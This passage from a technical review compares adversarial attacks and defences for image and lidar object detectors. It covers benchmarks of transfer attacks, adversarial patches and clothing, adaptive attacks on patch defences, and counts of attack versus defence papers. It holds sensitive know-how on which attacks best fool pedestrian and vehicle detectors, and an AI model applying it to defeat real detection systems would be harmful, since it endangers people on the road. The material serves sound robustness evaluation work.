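| Phantom Sponges | 70 | 90.0 | 0.23 |

At ε = 10, the maximum change is 10 for EBAD but more than 40 for CAA. Their changes are still about equally faint as measured by LPIPS, probably because CAA makes its largest changes at only a few pixels.

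LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes the original and the altered image through a network trained to classify images, and measures how much the network's internal features differ between the two. Identical images score 0. Winter and colleagues judged from examples that attacks scoring below about 0.2 are hard to see and that those above 0.3 leave visible marks, but they ran no study with human viewers. Scores vary a lot between images. CAA at 30 has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so it is faint in some photographs and obvious in others.

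Winter and colleagues use OSFD as their main example of why the largest pixel change is a poor guide to visibility. OSFD has the smallest such change in the table, but nearly twice the LPIPS score of EBAD at 10. The example is weaker than it looks because OSFD resizes images while it works, and they measured its largest pixel change at the attack's own size, but its LPIPS score and L2 distance after resizing the image back. VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, so if no value had changed by more than 7, the L2 distance could not exceed 7 × √(500 × 500 × 3), or about 6,060. The measured average was 8,256, so resizing must have increased the L2 distance, and probably the LPIPS score as well.

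LPIPS scores may also overstate how visible OSFD's changes are to a person, because OSFD works by distorting a network's internal features and LPIPS is computed from such features.

### Four attacks under the same conditions

Winter and colleagues published their benchmark in February 2026. They tested seven detectors trained on COCO on VOC 2007, whose classes COCO also covers. They chose recent attacks with public code that alter the whole image: the mislabelling attacks EBAD and CAA, along with OSFD and Phantom Sponges.

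No recent hiding attack of this type had public code, so the benchmark leaves out attacks that make a detector miss objects, the failure that would matter most to a pedestrian. It also leaves out patches, which are limited by their size and appearance instead of by a pixel budget.

Since mAP mixes different errors together, the benchmark adds two scores. Localisation AP (AP_loc) is AP with all the classes merged into one, so a stop sign labelled as an umbrella still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is

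CSR = real objects with a well-placed, correctly labelled box / all real objects

where the most confident well-placed box decides the label. Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but that isn't quite right. If an attack hides five objects out of ten, CSR is 50%, and if it mislabels five out of ten, CSR is also 50%. Only the hiding attack lowers AP_loc, though, so the two scores together can tell the attacks apart.

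On YOLOv3, EBAD lowered CSR by 51.0% and AP_loc by only 19.5%, as one would expect from a mislabelling attack. OSFD lowered AP_loc by 93.5%, to 5.2%, but left CSR at 25.6%, meaning that about a quarter of the objects still had a well-placed box with the right label. AP_loc fell much further than CSR because false boxes ranked above many of the well-placed boxes that remained.

The next table gives the relative fall in mAP, which is the fall divided by the clean score. CAA and EBAD are both set at 30. Both use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and EBAD here also queries YOLOv3 as it refines the attack. Each OSFD column is labelled with the detector on which Winter and colleagues computed the perturbation.

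| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
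| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD transfers far better than the other attacks. Perturbations made on YOLOv3 cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by 90.7%, from 79.3% to 7.4%, and cut the mAP of four other detectors by more than 84% each. In 2017, Xie and colleagues' perturbations lowered mAP by only about three points on a Faster R-CNN with a backbone the attack had not used. The budgets and test conditions differ, but a gap this large is good evidence that transfer attacks on digital images have improved.

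However, OSFD took 44 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA, so all three are too slow to attack live video. Phantom Sponges can attack live video because it applies the same perturbation to every image. But it lowered mAP by less than 20% on every detector, partly because it is designed to preserve real detections.

### Attacks that did not survive a small change

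Winter and colleagues considered two more attacks for the benchmark, including TOG, but dropped both. They generated TOG's perturbations on the YOLOv3 included with its code, then tested them on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software library. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| TOG attack | YOLOv3 from TOG's code | YOLOv3 from MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Untargeted | 1.9 | 59.5 |
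| Hiding | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Inventing | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.4 | 69.7 |

The hiding attack removed more than three-quarters of the first model's mAP and about an eighth of the second's, although both are YOLOv3. An attacker who knew only that a camera used YOLOv3 would gain little from TOG. Even on the version it targeted, TOG was less effective than in Chow and colleagues' tests, where the hiding attack left an mAP of 0.31% and the inventing attack left 1.41%. Differences in settings or in how the attacked images were saved could explain the gap.

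The other was AFOG, the 2025 attack on transformer detectors. With changes of up to 30, it cut DETR's mAP from 80.3% to 13.2% on images at the size the attack uses. When Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP was 66.6%. They had full access to DETR, so the weaker result wasn't a failure to transfer to another model. The perturbation depended on the exact arrangement of pixels, which resizing blurs. Many systems resize camera images before detection, and an attacker who edits the image before that step would face the same problem.

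Both exclusions make sense in a benchmark about transfer, but they affect its results. The remaining attacks are included partly because they transfer, and AFOG was one of the few attacks built on a transformer detector.

### Do attacks fail on transformers?

Winter and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they tested fail to transfer to "modern transformer-based architectures like DINO", but only their DINO results support this. DETR, also a transformer detector, lost 89.5% of its mAP to OSFD made on YOLOv3. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that has a Swin transformer backbone in this benchmark, lost 85.5%. Under EBAD, DETR lost more than FCOS, a convolutional detector with the same backbone.

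DINO held up well. It lost 27.3% of its mAP to OSFD attacks built on YOLOv3, and less than 5% to either EBAD or CAA. Winter and colleagues suggest that DINO and YOLOX were robust partly because none of these attacks were built on them. But none were built on DETR or FCOS either, and OSFD reduced the mAP of those detectors by about 90%.

The backbone explains more of the difference. When OSFD used Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, the other two detectors with that backbone lost 93.4% and 96.7%, while detectors with different backbones lost 78% or less. This agrees with Li, Chen and Hu's finding that perturbations transfer most easily between detectors that share a backbone. It would also explain why DINO lost the most, 40.2%, when OSFD used Mask R-CNN, whose Swin-T backbone is a much smaller version of DINO's Swin-L.

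Accuracy is another possible explanation. DINO, YOLOX and Mask R-CNN have the highest clean scores in the benchmark and are also the three that lost least to EBAD and CAA. YOLOX has no transformer in it, yet it lost less than Mask R-CNN did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest borrowing a measure from image classification that allows for this:

effective robustness = score under attack − β(clean score)

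Here β is the expected score under attack for a detector with a given clean accuracy, estimated from many detectors. Only the part of a detector's score above β counts in its favour. Seven detectors using four backbone families are too few to estimate β reliably, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of DINO's accuracy, size and design.

An attack optimised on DINO itself would be more informative. Winter and colleagues say one reason so few exist is that the code for EBAD, CAA and OSFD depends on old versions of MMDetection that don't include DINO. Until somebody rewrites these attacks, DINO will look robust partly because they can't be optimised on it.

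### Physical attacks in a simulator

Comparing physical attacks is harder because light, angle and distance vary between photographs of a printed patch. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison in the driving simulator CARLA. They imported 23 published attacks, mostly vehicle camouflage and patterns for people to wear, and applied them to simulated vehicles, pedestrians and signs. For each attack in the main experiment, they generated 7,200 images under the same set of conditions: ten types of weather, eight directions around the object, two camera heights, five distances and several locations. They then ran 48 detectors (25 one-stage, 15 two-stage and eight transformer-based) on the images.

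Many attacks did much worse than their original papers reported. Attacks on vehicles lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50%, but attacks on people lowered it by less than 20%. Some clothing patterns even made people easier to detect. AdvTexture, Hu and colleagues' repeating cloth pattern, was the most effective attack on people, which fits its purpose of working from many angles. Most of the others are flat patches optimised for a front view.

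To find out why the results were so much lower, Lian and colleagues repeated several vehicle attacks on YOLOv7 without bad weather, night scenes or long distances. The attacks became noticeably more effective, so the attacks' original tests had probably been easier. Most of the patterns are also older than the newest detectors in the test, and nobody reoptimised them for those detectors.

Lian and colleagues tested a car covered in random noise, a control that many attack papers lack. The table compares it with ACTIVE, a 2023 vehicle camouflage that is one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark. Each cell gives the percentages for an ordinary car, random noise and ACTIVE, in that order.

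| Detector | mAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 / 37.5 / 14.1 | 84.6 / 47.9 / 26.8 |
| ATSS (one-stage) | 83.0 / 47.7 / 23.1 | 97.3 / 80.8 / 51.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 / 79.1 / 76.1 | 97.5 / 91.9 / 90.3 |
| DETR | 63.6 / 11.4 / 4.8 | 74.6 / 32.8 / 23.2 |
| DDQ (transformer) | 80.9 / 55.0 / 45.7 | 98.3 / 97.6 / 97.2 |

PADetBench defines attack success as the fall in a detector's score relative to its score on the ordinary car. ACTIVE's success against Faster R-CNN's recall is 68%, but random noise achieves 43%. An odd-looking car is already hard for this detector to find, and the optimised pattern adds only the other 25 percentage points. Five of the eight adversarial patterns for vehicles left Faster R-CNN with higher recall than random noise did. A success rate can therefore be misleading without a noise control. The result isn't evidence that the patterns' designers failed,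 because some of the eight were designed to fool aerial detectors or distance estimates.

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP for physical attacks because one minus recall is the share of objects that the detector misses. DDQ's results show a drawback of this choice. Its recall hardly changed under ACTIVE, and they count it among the robust detectors, but its mAP fell from 80.9% to 45.7%. False boxes must have scored higher than many of the boxes on real cars. A deployed system that ignored low-scoring boxes might then miss cars that count as found in the recall figure.

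YOLOv8 and other recent YOLO models did well on both measures. But the attackers never had access to these detectors, so the results are evidence only about transfer. A camouflage optimised against YOLOv8 could be much more effective.

DINO is also in this benchmark, but with a ResNet-50 backbone instead of Swin-L. Its mAP was 78.0% on ordinary cars, 35.1% with random noise and 23.6% with ACTIVE. The attacks are too different from OSFD for a direct comparison, but random noise alone cut DINO's mAP by more than half, so its transformer design probably doesn't make it robust. The Swin-L backbone is a more likely reason for its robustness in the other benchmark.

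All these results depend on how closely CARLA resembles a real street. Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated images from a set in which every image is simulated. This shows that the images can fool people, but not that detectors respond to a simulated pattern as they would to a printed one. Nguyen and colleagues made the same complaint about an earlier benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, which simulated patches on road signs without measuring how closely the images matched real ones.

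### Old and new lidar detectors

Lidar detectors take a cloud of measured points instead of an image and return three-dimensional boxes. Their accuracy on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, has risen quickly, from an mAP of 35.9% for PointPillars to 70.5% for the newer FocalFormer3D. In July 2026, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues examined whether robustness had risen too, in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They tested those two detectors along with the older CenterPoint and the recent PillarNeSt.

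They used five attacks designed for lidar. Three come from a method called IoU-S, which lowers the detector's confidence, computed as

confidence = √(class probability × predicted IoU)

A car with a class probability of 0.9 and a predicted IoU of 0.4 gets a confidence of 0.6, so the attacker can lower the confidence by reducing either value. The three versions add, delete or move points. A fourth attack disrupts the detector's internal features, and the last, LiDAttack, is a black-box method that searches for small disguised changes. Each attack works better against some designs than others, so Chandorkar and colleagues chose the set to include at least one attack likely to exploit each detector's weaknesses.

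The definition of success also changed. Objects that the detector missed in the clean data no longer count, which lowers the success rate. An attack now also succeeds if the label is still right but the confidence drops below 0.15, which raises the rate. Both changes are sensible, but they make the new rates incomparable with older ones, which is the problem common tests are supposed to solve.

Moving points did the most damage to CenterPoint on nuScenes, reducing its AP for cars by 65.5%. Deleting points reduced it by 15.1% and adding points by 3.9%, while LiDAttack had no effect. Adding points reduced AP for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 21.9%, more than five times the loss for cars.

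Chandorkar and colleagues concluded that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors. They also found that detectors that divide space into small cubes (voxels) are more sensitive to moved points than those that divide it into vertical columns (pillars). *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang and Hou, 2022) had found that voxel detectors withstand moved points better than detectors that process the points directly. The two findings are compatible because they compare voxel detectors with different alternatives.

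Two old detectors and two new ones are enough to show that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better robustness, but too few to show which design choice is responsible. Chandorkar and colleagues also report that detectors without anchors (preset boxes that the model adjusts to fit objects) are less robust, but PointPillars is the only one of the four that uses anchors. It is also the oldest design and has the lowest clean score on both datasets.

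A larger comparison would have to run many models with conflicting software requirements, an obstacle Nguyen and colleagues also describe for image detectors. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (October 2026), a test framework for lidar detection and segmentation, uses Docker containers to package each program with the software it needs, so testers don't have to rebuild every model in one shared code base.

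## Common tests for patch defences, 2025 and 2026

A patch defence's score depends heavily on the patches used to test it. SAC, for example, protected detectors well against the kind of square noise patches it was trained on but did little against naturalistic ones. Zheng, Sun and colleagues therefore tested eleven defences against the same patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

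### Eleven defences, 94 patches

Zheng and colleagues made the patches with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They ran eight attacks on every detector and five on only one or two, which gave 94 patches. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from the Inria and COCO test sets, which made 94,000 images. They put patches meant to hide people on every labelled person. The attacker had full access to the detector but, in the main test, knew nothing about the defence.

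The patches have limited variety because 55 of the 94 come from two methods. Three of the eight main attacks are versions of T-SEA, and two are versions of Hu and colleagues' repeating texture.

The table gives AP for detecting people, in per cent, averaged over the 11 detectors. The worst case is the lowest score for any pairing of detector and attack in the main test. Adyolo is a YOLO detector trained to recognise patches as an extra class.

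| Defence | Clean images | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adyolo | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

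The averages of the top three defences differ by only 0.6 points, but their worst cases differ by almost 15. Attackers can choose their patch, so the worst case is the more useful figure. The worst-case column still leaves out some attacks, such as a patch from Wu, Lim and colleagues' invisibility-cloak method that cut AP with SAC to 4.17%.

The undefended average of 30.74% looks too low. Zheng and colleagues give separate undefended scores for five of the eight main attacks, ranging from 33.89% to 73.48%. Even if the other three attacks had cut AP to zero, the average over all eight would be 32.4%. The undefended average was probably measured on a harder set of patches than the defended averages, which would make NutNet's apparent gain of 46 points too large. Comparisons between defences are unaffected.

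Some rows also show results for modified defences. LGS normally only darkens suspicious areas, but Zheng and colleagues filled them in completely, as they did for the other defences. This may explain why LGS scored 71.58% here but failed against Thys and colleagues' patch in Jing and colleagues' tests. DIFFender's public code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts, which may partly explain its low score.

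On YOLOv7, two defences lowered AP under attack, from 65.14% without a defence to 63.66% with NutNet and 56.53% with DIFFender. NutNet also lowered clean AP from 95.58% to 87.20%, because it tends to mistake background for patches.

The leading defences differ more clearly in running time than in average AP. SAC takes 44 milliseconds per image and NutNet takes 71. PAD takes about 30 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph would travel more than 300 metres.

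### Finding the patch and finding the person

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, had the lowest attack success rate. PAD and SAC located Thys and colleagues' patch about equally well, each with an overlap (IoU) of about 21% between its mask and the true patch, but the detector's average precision (AP) was 68.36% with PAD and 52.37% with SAC.

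IoU can give two very different errors the same score. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels of a coat. One defence masks the whole patch and 4,000 pixels of the wall behind it, which gives an IoU of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. Another masks 200 pixels of the patch and nothing else, which also gives 0.2. The first defence removes the attack and leaves the person visible, while the second leaves most of the patch in place.

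A detector can still miss an object when the defence masks the patch perfectly. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located larger patches more accurately, but average precision (AP) was lower for those patches, probably because removing a large patch also removes much of the person.

### Why naturalistic patches get through

Against a GAN-generated patch that looks like a dog, an undefended detector scored 73.48% AP. SAC did not change that score, NutNet raised it by 7 points and PAD raised it by about 10. NutNet and PAD gained more against Thys and colleagues' patch, 38 and 34 points, but that patch also does far more damage to an undefended detector. With each of the six defences that Zheng and colleagues compared on this point, the detector still found people wearing the dog patch more easily than people wearing Thys and colleagues' patch.

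Earlier work held that naturalistic patches are harder to detect because they have less fine detail and so blend in. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequency content of naturalistic and ordinary patches and found little difference. They then used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the average and spread of a network's features. For patches made on Faster R-CNN, the FID was 57 to 75 between the three ordinary types and 149 to 173 between naturalistic and ordinary patches. Training a defence on ordinary patches therefore gives it no examples similar to naturalistic ones.

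The repeating texture made on YOLOv2 is an exception that supports this explanation. It looks nothing like a natural picture, but it was also far from the other ordinary patches, and it did best against NAPGuard on that detector.

The explanation works less well for NutNet and DIFFender, which detect departures from clean images instead of similarity to known patches. The naturalistic patches made on Faster R-CNN had an FID of more than 155 from clean images, compared with 91 to 127 for the ordinary ones, so these defences should have detected them more easily. NutNet processes an image in small blocks, and a block of realistic fur may look normal even if the whole patch does not.

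### Retraining on more kinds of patch

More varied training should help if defences fail because the patches are unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues retrained the defences SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60% of their images and tested each against seven attacks. Average precision (AP) rose by a mean of 15.09 points.

That average covers five attacks included in the training data, where the mean gain was 9.6 points, and two left out of it, where the mean gain was 28.7 points. Each patch has 1,000 images, and the training set's 56,400 images are not a multiple of that, so the same patches probably appear in both the training and test images. The gain on the two attacks left out of training is a better sign that the defences learned something general. But a single result, SAC's rise from 4.17% to 71.29% against the invisibility-cloak patch, accounts for about a fifth of the total gain. Adyolo reached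 only 22.36% against the same patch.

Other training sets gave mixed results. Retraining SAC on GAP, an older collection of 25 patch types, raised its score against the cloak patch to 63.19%, most of the way to the new dataset's result. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches, lowered its score from 52.21% to 43.85%. All these gains were measured against fixed patches, and an attacker who can inspect the retrained defence could look for a patch it still misses.

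### Printed patches and larger photographs

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone, collecting 540 frames at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from many angles. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Most defences that did well on digital images also did well here. The exception was PAD, which found the patches but also mistook people for patches and blackened them.

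In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) recorded 600 frames of people wearing a printed patch 12 inches square. Their defence, also called DisPatch, regenerates the whole image with a diffusion model, then replaces the parts of the original that differ most from the regenerated version. On YOLOv3, the patch hid people in 80% to 100% of frames without a defence, 23% to 27% with NutNet, 21% to 40% with PAD and 17% to 26% with DisPatch. They counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence was below 0.9, so a detector with a normal threshold would have missed fewer people.

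In Ma and colleagues' digital tests, on Inria photographs and three detectors, PAD did best of the existing defences, with an average mAP under attack of 87.2%, but it took over a minute per image. Jedi scored 83.4% and NutNet 81.2%, whereas NutNet had beaten Jedi by almost 18 points in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Ma and colleagues used fewer detectors and weaker patches, which left mAP at 68.6% without a defence. The ranking of defences can therefore change from one common test to another.

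The two studies also had different results for patches that create false objects. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD and NutNet stopped these patches completely on six detectors, but they tested only one patch. Ma and colleagues tested 873 APRICOT photographs and found that untargeted patches, which can produce any false label, still succeeded 33.8% of the time with PAD and 25.0% with NutNet, compared with 42.4% without a defence. In some images, PAD blackened the patch and the detector detected the black shape as an object.

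Another weakness of the benchmark is that it resizes every image to 416 × 416 pixels. Cao and colleagues tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution driving images, where many pedestrians are small. NAPGuard's AP for locating patches fell from 99.46% on Inria to between 43% and 58% on the driving sets. PAD often missed the patch and masked buildings instead, and on two of the four driving sets the attack succeeded more often with PAD than without it.

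### SAC falls, PAD holds

The benchmark's adaptive attacks target both the defence and the detector. Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, and designed new ones for the other defences. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attack's loss, so that the patch was also optimised to evade the defence. For LGS, they rewarded smooth patches.

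To attack PAD, Zheng and colleagues required the patch to match its surroundings in content and image quality, the two properties that PAD checks. They did not compute gradients through the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which PAD uses to outline suspicious regions. Their results appear in a chart without exact scores. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD stayed relatively robust. They attribute PAD's robustness to SAM's complexity, which they say makes gradients hard to optimise. Similarly, they attribute DIFFender's advantage over NutNet to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model.

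Both reasons describe gradient masking, so an attacker who uses Athalye and colleagues' methods to get better gradients may defeat these defences. The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is stronger. Zheng and colleagues argue that any patch, however it was made, is weaker without the extreme activations or high entropy that these two defences detect.

The attack on PAD also required the patch to match its surroundings, which is unnecessary as long as the final output contains no person. Because PAD tends to black out people, a patch might succeed by making PAD erase the wearer. The consistency requirement rules out such patches, but an attack that targets the final output could find them.

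A gradient-based attack on PAD would run the real defence forwards and use smooth approximations of its histograms, JPEG compression and thresholds to compute gradients. SAM is a neural network, so it already has gradients, but the steps that select regions from its output may not. A second attack should search without gradients, starting from the best patch found so far. If neither attack lowers AP much, even with many more steps and several starting points, PAD is probably robust within the threat model tested. If AP falls sharply, the original attack was too weak.

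PAD takes 30 seconds per image, so the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows its gradient-free attack would take about 42 hours for a single photograph. Making a patch that works on many people would take longer, because it needs many photographs.

DisPatch's adaptive test has a similar problem, and there the figures reveal it. The attack minimised

L = L_attack + α · L_evade

where L_evade is the difference between the patch and its regenerated version. With α = 0, an ordinary patch cut YOLOv3's mAP to 49.8% without the defence and 90.3% with it. With α = 0.5, the figures were 76.1% and 90.8%. The adaptive patch was much weaker against the bare detector and no better against the defended one, so an attacker would do better to use the ordinary patch. Ma and colleagues show that the gradients of the two losses mostly point in opposing directions and take this as evidence of robustness. But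 the patch doesn't have to survive regeneration unchanged. It has to hide the person in the image that the detector finally receives, and the attack did not optimise for that directly.

### Adaptive tests from 2026

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests several older defences with adaptive attacks and proposes a new defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). ASD measures how strongly brightness varies at several scales and blurs the areas where it varies most. It works best with an adversarially trained detector.

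The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people in the Inria photographs and in rendered images of clothing. In each cell, the first figure is for an ordinary detector and the second for an adversarially trained one. The columns are Thys and colleagues' patch, Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, Hu and colleagues' repeating texture and the camouflage texture AdvCaT.

| Defence | Patch | T-shirt | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
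|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 / 55.5 | 8.9 / 9.6 | 0.2 / 29.1 | 0.3 / 39.6 |
| SAC | 57.7 / 55.5 | 35.5 / 9.0 | 0.3 / 26.1 | 0.7 / 41.0 |
| Jedi | 64.4 / 72.0 | 27.4 / 30.2 | 2.3 / 28.6 | 0.7 / 40.7 |
| LGS | 24.8 / 63.3 | 3.5 / 35.4 | 3.9 / 44.6 | 4.3 / 44.1 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 / 82.1 | 10.9 / 36.8 | 2.2 / 27.6 | 0.4 / 41.3 |
| ASD | 58.8 / 88.0 | 60.2 / 62.0 | 15.9 / 70.1 | 4.7 / 54.6 |

Without adversarial training, no older defence kept AP above 5% against either clothing texture. NAPGuard had averaged 85.81% on Faster R-CNN against Zheng and colleagues' fixed patches, but fell to 47.0% against an adaptive patch.

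SAC's 57.7% may still be too high. Zhang and colleagues attacked SAC and Jedi using gradients computed as if the defence left the image unchanged. But SAC blackens the patch, so these gradients contain no information about how the patch could avoid being masked.

They tested ASD more thoroughly, trying three adaptive attacks and reporting the lowest score. On an ordinary detector, an attack using direct gradients left AP at 71.7%, while one that limited the patch to a narrow band of greys that ASD can't flag left it at 58.8%. They argue that adversarial training covers this gap because a pattern with little variation must be a small change to the image. Their proof shows only the converse, that a small change has little variation. A plain grey square has no variation, yet it can differ greatly from the coat under it. The combination of ASD and adversarial training did score well in the tests,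 but the proof doesn't explain why.

Training alone may also provide most of the benefit against clothing. Li, Zhu and colleagues' PBCAT, which does not clean the image, had come within 10 points of ASD's best score against the repeating texture and slightly exceeded ASD's best score against AdvCaT.

Patch optimisation is unreliable enough to distort these comparisons. On an adversarially trained YOLOv8, the T-shirt attack left AP at 43.5% with no further defence, but at 20% to 26% when any of six older defences, including SAC, was added. SAC had not changed this detector's clean AP, and all six defences are unlikely to have made the detector so much easier to attack. More likely, the optimisation got stuck when attacking the detector alone, making the 43.5% too high. Testing every patch against every version of the system would have revealed this.

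### One set of clothes

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a more damaging result, because the attack was designed without using seven of the nine defences it was tested against. The researchers optimised one texture against three versions of Faster R-CNN, one undefended, one adversarially trained and one defended by clipping large internal features. They printed the texture on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning around in them. The clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames and from the nine defended versions in 64.84% to 98.44%.

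With SAC and NAPGuard, the attack success rates were exactly the same as with the undefended detector on all four sets of clothes in the study, so these defences apparently did not help detect anyone the clothes had hidden. Adversarial training did best, holding the success rate to 5.47% for clothes made against the undefended detector, but clothes made against the adversarially trained detector succeeded in 76.56% of frames.

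A control with random textures exposed a different fault in SAC. In digital tests, SAC reduced AP for people in randomly patterned clothes from 88.52% to 48.46%, even though the patterns were not adversarial. This fault had not appeared in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, where SAC had a perfect record on clean photographs.

The clothes study did not include PAD or NutNet. Other recent attacks target single defences. NAPGuard flagged the patterns from *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on roadside pedestrian detectors, in only one of 525 real-world images. *IAP* (2025), a nearly invisible patch, had a 100% success rate against SAC, though it attacked an image classifier.

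### Measured scores and guarantees

Zheng and colleagues also tested the two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. With one T-SEA patch in each image, YOLOv3's AP was 32.20% without a defence, 68.50% with DetectorGuard and 69.16% with ObjectSeeker. It was 87.42% with NutNet and 87.37% with NAPGuard.

It would be wrong to conclude that NutNet offers more assured protection. All these figures measure performance against one type of patch, and none is a guarantee. For a given defence and set of objects,

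certified recall ≤ recall under the worst allowed patch ≤ recall under any patch tested

Testing can lower the upper limit on a defence's worst-case performance, but only a proof can raise the lower limit. For a patch covering 1% of the image, ObjectSeeker's lower limit on VOC was 18.0%. NutNet has no proof, so its lower limit is zero, and its true worst case could be well above or well below ObjectSeeker's.

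AP is also a poor measure of what the certified defences guarantee. DetectorGuard raises alerts but doesn't restore missing boxes, so its AP depends on how the test counts those alerts. ObjectSeeker's main guarantee requires only a box over some part of the object, whereas AP here requires an IoU of 0.5. In Ma and colleagues' tests, where every person wore a patch, ObjectSeeker's average mAP was 49.7%, compared with 68.6% without a defence. Its main threat model doesn't cover several patches per image, and its merged boxes may also have been too large to count as correct.

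### What a credible test should report

Each of these studies leaves out at least one result that another shows to be important. A credible test of a patch defence for detectors should report at least the following:

- **The threat model:** the size, number and position of the patches, and what the attacker knows about the detector and the defence.
- **Harmless images:** AP on clean photographs, including high-resolution scenes with small objects, and on objects carrying random patterns as large as the patches.
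- **Protection of the object:** AP and the attack success rate at a stated confidence threshold, for each detector and attack, with the worst case beside the average. Accuracy in locating the patch can't replace these.
- **Adaptive attacks on the final output:** one that uses gradients through the whole defence, averaged over any randomness, and one that uses none. Testers should also try every patch on every version of the system and report the lowest score.
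- **Signs of a weak attack:** how the score changes with more optimisation steps, new starting points and larger patches. An adaptive patch that does less damage than an ordinary one means the attack needs more work.
- **Printed patches:** results by distance, angle and light, with some patches designed against the defence being tested.
- **Running time:** seconds per image on named hardware, with and without an attack.
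- **Any guarantee:** certified recall, reported separately from measured recall on the same objects.

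## Counting attack and defence papers, and the dispute over what the counts mean, 2022 to 2026

In a position paper of May 2026, Zhang found that attack papers outnumber defence papers in the AI security literature, and argued that the field should reward defence research more. Smaller counts of papers on object detectors also show more attacks than defences. This is unsurprising, because testing a patch defence thoroughly takes far more work than showing that one patch fools one detector. But the size of the imbalance depends heavily on which papers one counts, and whether it is a problem is open to dispute.

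### How Zhang counted

Zhang started from 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, mostly from leading security conferences. These are long reviews that organise the research on a topic. Annotators labelled each work in the reviews' bibliographies using its title and the passage that cited it, and checked the abstract if they were still unsure. A paper counted as an attack if its main contribution was a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it prevented, detected, reduced or certified against such exploits. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no clear main contribution. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

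Zhang acknowledges that the counts include only papers that reviewers chose to cite. The labels also fit some work badly. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, and their paper would probably count as an attack under these rules, although defenders learned from it how to test their own work. A benchmark such as RobustBench would count as neither an attack nor a defence.

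The yearly numbers of attack and defence papers were similar until about 2015. Attack papers became more numerous from 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the years it takes to write and publish reviews, which therefore cite few recent papers.

### How stable the ratio is

Zhang's appendix lists the number of attack and defence papers in each review, so readers can check how much the total depends on any one review. The first ratio in the table is Zhang's, and the others are recalculations from the appendix. These recalculations count a paper once for each review that cites it.

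| Papers counted | Attacks | Defences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 reviews, each paper once | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 reviews, repeats included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either of those two | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| All 16, with the labels swapped in the review of anti-facial-recognition tools | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

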